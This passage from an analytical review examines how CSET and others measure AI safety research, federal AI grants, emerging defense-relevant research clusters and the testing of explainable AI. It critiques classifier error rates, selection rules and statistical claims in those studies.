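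ETO's scores imply that safety papers made up about 31% of the checking set and that its classifier wrongly selected about 13% of the rest. Applied to 2 million AI papers, that error rate would produce more than 250,000 wrong selections, several times ETO's whole count. The classifier must therefore do much better on ordinary AI papers, which are easier to rule out than the borderline cases that staff collected. How much better is unknown, and a difference of one percentage point in the error rate would change the count by about 20,000 papers. ETO acknowledges the false positives and calls its figures estimates.

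### Two studies of research clusters

Reading a sample of the selected papers is one way to limit this problem. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, did so for three topics:

- Robustness research tries to keep systems working under attack or in unfamiliar conditions.
- Interpretability research tries to make a model's inner workings understandable.
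- Reward learning has a system learn what its objective should be, where developers would normally specify it.

They began with 42 clusters in which at least half of the papers were about AI and at least 5% contained one of their keywords. After reading 20 to 30 titles from each, they kept 13. They read random titles and abstracts from those 13 and kept the eight clusters in which at least 40% of the papers seemed relevant, which contained 15,197 papers in total. In the largest cluster, which was almost entirely about inputs designed to make AI systems fail, an estimated 96% of the papers were relevant.

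This method gives a rough error rate for each cluster, but it misses safety papers in clusters that are mainly about something else. Toner and Acharya call their study exploratory and do not claim to cover the whole field. They also found differences between areas of safety research that a single total would not show. The number of Chinese papers on robustness grew rapidly between 2018 and 2020 but remained below the U.S. number. In interpretability, the European Union was a close second to the United States, and China was far behind.

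A 2023 CSET data brief started from the terms people use for trustworthy AI and identified 18 clusters. Explainability was forming its own research areas, while reliability seemed to be a standard measure that researchers apply widely. A cluster search is therefore better suited to finding work on explainability than work on reliability. Schoeberl and colleagues later reviewed work on explainability.

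### Papers as a measure of effort

Even a perfect count of safety papers would be a poor measure of how much work goes into safety. ETO's figures leave out unpublished company research and papers written only in Chinese. Much of the work that safety researchers publish appears in reports, workshop papers and blog posts, which the LessWrong study lists as omissions.

AI tools are changing how much work a paper represents. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, written for arXiv, Boboris (2026) reports that arXiv's monthly submissions roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris says AI tools are helping to drive the increase by making parts of research faster and easier. arXiv tightened its limit on submissions per person on October 1, but Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server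 keep rising despite author cap* (2026) puts October's total at about 42,000.

If a paper takes half as much work as before, the same effort can produce twice as many. ETO's newest safety figures end in 2024, before the latest doubling, but later editions will include it. Safety's share of AI papers should be affected less than the total if the tools speed up safety researchers and other AI researchers about equally.

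## Three applied studies: federal grants, emerging research and explainable AI

Schoeberl and his co-authors also used research data to study public spending, look for promising new work and review how researchers test explainable AI. The results of each study depend partly on which grants, clusters or papers the authors included.

### Federal grants for AI

In *Spurring Science*, Schoeberl and Dohmen (2023) asked how U.S. agencies use grants to support AI research and whether they treat it differently from other research. They used data from Dimensions, a commercial research database, on 235,692 grants with start dates from January 2017 to May 2023. The data cover only competitive grants, which pay for a specific project, and exclude block grants, which provide large sums for broad, long-term research.

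Dimensions listed funders at different levels of government, so the authors reorganized them into 45 agencies. They treated the National Institutes of Health (NIH) as one agency because its institutes award grants in similar ways, but kept the Army, Navy and Air Force separate because each runs its own process. They classified each recipient as industry, academia or other based on the lead researcher's institution.

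AI accounted for 19,459 grants, or 8.3% of the total. Its share stayed at 8–9% of grants a year, and at about 8% of the money, even as policymakers paid more attention to the subject. The three agencies that awarded the most AI grants gave AI very different shares of their grants:

| Agency | All grants | AI grants | AI share of the agency's grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | 67,000 | 8,800 | 13% |
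| Navy | about 8,200 | 2,300 | 28% |
| NIH | 89,000 | 2,000 | 2% |

The Navy's total follows from its other two figures. The Army and Air Force also devoted about a quarter of their grants to AI.

Companies received 23% of AI grants but only 6% of grants in other fields. The brief's conclusion turns this into a claim that industry received four times as many grants for AI as for other fields, which is wrong. Industry's share was about four times as high, not its number of grants. AI made up 23% of all grants to companies, so companies received more than three times as many grants for other research as for AI. (The two figures of 23% match only because the total number of grants to companies was close to the total number of AI grants.)

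Even the fourfold difference in shares may be an overestimate. Schoeberl and Dohmen also report that industry received about 9% of all grants. If it received 23% of AI grants, it must have received at least 7% of the rest, which would make the ratio closer to three. Grants with several field labels, or none, might explain the mismatch.

The authors suggest that the government may turn to companies for AI research because the private sector leads in AI, though they did not test this. The mix of agencies could produce a similar gap, because defense agencies tend to give a larger share of their grants both to companies and to AI research. Suppose a military agency awards 1,000 grants, 250 of them for AI, and gives companies 60% of its grants in every field. A civilian agency awards 10,000 grants, 800 of them for AI, and gives companies 5% in every field. Companies then receive 190 of the 1,050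 AI grants (18%) and 910 of the 9,950 others (9%). Their share is twice as high in AI, although neither agency favors companies for AI research. Comparing AI grants with other grants inside each agency would show how much of the real gap comes from the mix of agencies.

AI grants to companies were also fairly small, on average less than half the size of companies' grants in other fields. They made up 23% of industry's grants but only 11% of its grant money, about $4.39 billion. Schoeberl and Dohmen found 61% of the companies with AI grants in Crunchbase, a business database, and 78% of those had 100 or fewer employees. Crunchbase covers small companies less well than large ones, so the true share of small companies is probably higher.

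Institutions with more than one grant made up 61% of AI grant recipients and 70% of recipients across all fields. This difference is weak evidence that AI funding is more open to newcomers, because the full set has 12 times as many grants, which gives an institution many more chances to appear in it twice.

The study's main weakness is its definition of AI. Schoeberl and Dohmen used a Dimensions category called "Artificial Intelligence and Image Processing", which a proprietary program assigns. The category could include image processing that involves no AI, and it could miss a medical grant for detecting tumors with machine learning. Four months earlier, Schoeberl and other colleagues had shown how much the choice of method changes which papers count as AI, but he and Dohmen used only one definition in the grants brief. If Dimensions files new uses of AI under medicine or agriculture, the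 steady 8–9% could hide growth.

The authors checked the data by reading the titles and descriptions of 200 randomly chosen grants, and they judged the labels reliable enough for their purpose. But a sample of that size would contain only about 17 grants labeled as AI. Even if 15 of the 17 had the right label, the category's true precision could plausibly be from about 65% to 98%.

Agencies also report their grants unevenly, which weakens comparisons between agencies. Some records name only the Department of Defense as the funder, although the department itself does not award competitive grants. Schoeberl and Dohmen could not trace these grants to a particular agency, so they put them in a miscellaneous group.

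### Searching for research that experts may have missed

In their 2024 study, Probasco and Schoeberl tried to show planners promising research they did not already know about. Keyword searches require an analyst to know what to search for, so the researchers started instead with papers from the Defense Department and its affiliated organizations. They then looked for those papers in the Map of Science, where citations link the papers in each cluster.

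Of the map's 85,643 clusters, 34,387 contained at least one of these papers. The authors could have chosen the AI clusters where defense papers were most concentrated, but these mostly covered familiar military subjects, such as unmanned vehicles and spotting targets in infrared images. They looked instead for clusters that met four conditions:

- At least one defense paper was either a "core" paper, meaning one of the most closely connected to the rest of the cluster, or among the cluster's ten most cited.
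- A paper in another cluster had cited one of the defense papers.
- The cluster as a whole ranked high for citations from other clusters.
- CSET's AI classifier had marked at least half of the cluster's papers as AI.

Seventeen clusters remained. Probasco and Schoeberl wanted no more than 20, which they guessed was the most that experts could review. They give the 80th percentile as the cutoff for citations from other clusters, though all 17 were at or above the 90th.

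They used percentiles because a cluster with thousands of papers usually has more new papers and more citations than one with 150. They sorted clusters into three size groups (under 200 papers, 200 to 999, and 1,000 or more) and three age groups, based on the average age of each cluster's papers. They then ranked each cluster only against others of similar size and age.

The growth percentile ranks each cluster against others in the same size and age groups by the number of papers it added from 2019 to 2023. It measures recent output, not whether output is rising. A cluster that published 100 papers every year would get the same score as one in the same groups that published 20, 60, 100, 140 and 180, because both added 500. The groups are also broad, so a cluster of 950 papers has an advantage over one of 210 in the same group.

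The export percentile measures how often papers in other clusters cite a cluster's recent work. Probasco and Schoeberl ranked each article from the past five years by these citations and averaged the rankings across the cluster. They hoped a high score would indicate research on its way to practical use. But the citing papers may be just as theoretical, and the score doesn't distinguish between citations from two clusters and citations from 50. A cluster on the theory and training of deep neural networks was at the 99th percentile, and the experts learned little from seeing it on the list.

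The authors sent the list to six people with experience of AI at the Defense Department and held a group discussion a week later. A cluster on forging images and detecting forgeries surprised the experts most, and most of them did not know about it. They thought it could matter for disinformation and clandestine operations. They also noticed that eight clusters, on subjects such as legged robots, soft robots, object tracking and path planning, related to robots and how they navigate. Together, these advances could affect the military's work on drones.

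The experts also noticed that large language models were missing from the list. Probasco and Schoeberl attribute this to the delay between a discovery and the papers about it. CSET also rebuilt its clusters only every two years, so very new research might still have been part of an older cluster. Neither delay fully explains the omission, because the method missed almost all research on language. Natural language processing is decades older than ChatGPT, yet papers on it made up no more than 2% of any cluster on the list.

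The selection rules are a more likely cause. A cluster on language models could qualify only if a defense paper was among its core or most-cited papers, which is hard in a large field led by companies such as Google and OpenAI. The defense collection also leaves out papers that university researchers wrote with the department's funding. The AI requirement is unlikely to be the cause, because CSET's classifier counts language research as AI. Probasco and Schoeberl acknowledge that their selection strategy shaped the list. Recording where the language clusters dropped out would have shown which rule excluded them.

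The workshop shows that experts can use such a list and that it can introduce them to unfamiliar work, but not that the percentiles found better clusters than a simpler method would have. Six experts might have found something surprising in any 17 AI clusters, and nobody gave a similar group a random selection for comparison. The robotics result is also weak evidence of discovery, because the Pentagon already had a major drone program, Replicator. The participants with the largest professional networks, built to keep up with new technology, had less use for the list.

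A fairer test would mix the 17 clusters with randomly chosen AI clusters that also contained defense papers, and have experts rate them all without knowing which were which. The authors could also test whether the method can identify research that will later matter by applying their rules to publications up to 2015 and seeing what became of the selected clusters. They call the study a proof of concept and say that the method will not reliably predict how people will use new technologies.

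### How researchers test explainable AI

Clusters can show that a subject is growing, but not how well its researchers support their claims. CSET had already found that explainability was forming research areas of its own. *Putting Explainable AI to the Test* (Narayanan, Schoeberl and Rudner, 2025) examines how researchers test it by reviewing papers on recommendation systems, which suggest things such as films or products and often explain why.

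Governments often ask for AI to be "explainable" or "interpretable", but researchers did not use either word consistently or clearly distinguish between them. Narayanan and colleagues found that researchers described these terms in four ways: by relying on other principles, by referring to the system's technical design, by defining the purpose as giving a rationale for recommendations, or by describing the results that explanations should achieve. Two developers could therefore claim to meet a requirement for explainability while building different things.

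The review identifies five ways of evaluating these systems:

- **Case studies** present examples of the system's explanations.
- **Comparative evaluations** measure the system against alternatives.
- **Parameter tuning** tests how the system performs with different settings.
- **Surveys** ask people what they think of the system or its explanations.
- **Operational evaluations** test the system in use.

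Narayanan and colleagues distinguish between correctness, whether a system matches its designers' specifications, and effectiveness, whether it works as intended in the real world. For example, a film service might tell a viewer, "Recommended because you watched this space drama." Its specification might require it to name the film that most influenced the recommendation. To test correctness, researchers could remove each film from the viewer's history in turn and check that removing the space drama lowers the recommendation's score the most. To test effectiveness, they could show explanations to only half of the viewers and see whether those viewers choose films they later rate highly more often than the others do. The system could name the right film every time and still fail the effectiveness test if viewers ignore the explanations.

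The papers strongly favored tests of correctness. Werner (2025) reports in *Report Finds Gaps in AI Explainability Testing, Calls for Stronger Evaluation Standards* that 88% of them used case studies and 63% comparative evaluations, while 19% used surveys and 4% operational evaluations. A paper could use several approaches, but these figures mean at least 77% used neither a survey nor an operational evaluation.

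A much larger study found even fewer tests with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) used keywords to find 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 contained terms that suggested a human evaluation. The team read those and found that 128, or 0.7% of the full set, included a human study.

That 0.7% is probably too low, because the search could miss human studies described in other words. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, says that fewer than a dozen of about 1,000 papers that never mentioned humans offered any kind of validation. If the same was true of all the papers outside the 253, the total would still be below 2%. The search may also have included papers that mention interpretability without proposing a way to explain anything, which would also make the percentage too low.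 The 19% for surveys comes from a narrower set of papers and a different definition, so the higher figure doesn't show that recommendation researchers are more careful. Both studies suggest that most papers on explainable AI don't test their explanations on people.

More tests with people would not be enough, however. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) call human evaluation the gold standard for judging whether explanations help people. But they warn that an explanation can seem plausible without being faithful, which means accurately reflecting how the model reached its answer. People also tend to trust a prediction more when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation closely. A film service might therefore do well in a survey by giving appealing but false reasons for its recommendations.

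People can't easily detect this problem by looking. Dembinsky and colleagues give the example of an image model that identifies a bird, with a heatmap of the parts of the picture that supposedly influenced the answer. If the heatmap highlights an unexpected area, either the model used the wrong part of the picture or the heatmap is wrong, and a viewer can't tell which. The researchers therefore want separate automatic measures of faithfulness. They found 362 publications that introduce or use such measures, and sorted the measures into 41 groups.

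Their review also gives reason to doubt that researchers tested correctness well. Case studies were the most common approach in the recommendation papers, with an 88% share, but Dembinsky and colleagues point out that researchers can choose examples that make their method look good. A few examples also aren't enough to compare methods reliably.

Effectiveness also depends on whose goals an explanation is meant to serve. *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (2022), an earlier survey of the subject, lists users, the companies that provide recommendations and the people who design the models among the possible beneficiaries. For example, an explanation that persuades someone to buy a disappointing product is effective for the seller but not for the buyer.

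Narayanan and colleagues advise policymakers to invest in standards for AI safety evaluations and in a workforce that can judge whether those evaluations work in different settings. The inconsistent definitions support the advice on standards, because a rule that only requires "explainability" lets developers decide what it means. A useful standard would have to specify both the claim and how to test it. For example, a developer who says that explanations help users catch mistakes should have to show that users catch more mistakes with explanations than without them.

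The review covers only one type of AI system, and the researchers say more work is needed to know whether the pattern holds elsewhere. They studied published papers partly because companies do not always disclose their evaluations. A company with a popular recommendation service can run experiments on its users far more easily than most university researchers. The 4% figure for operational evaluations may therefore understate how often companies test explanations in use, though they may be testing whether the explanations increase sales rather than whether they help users.
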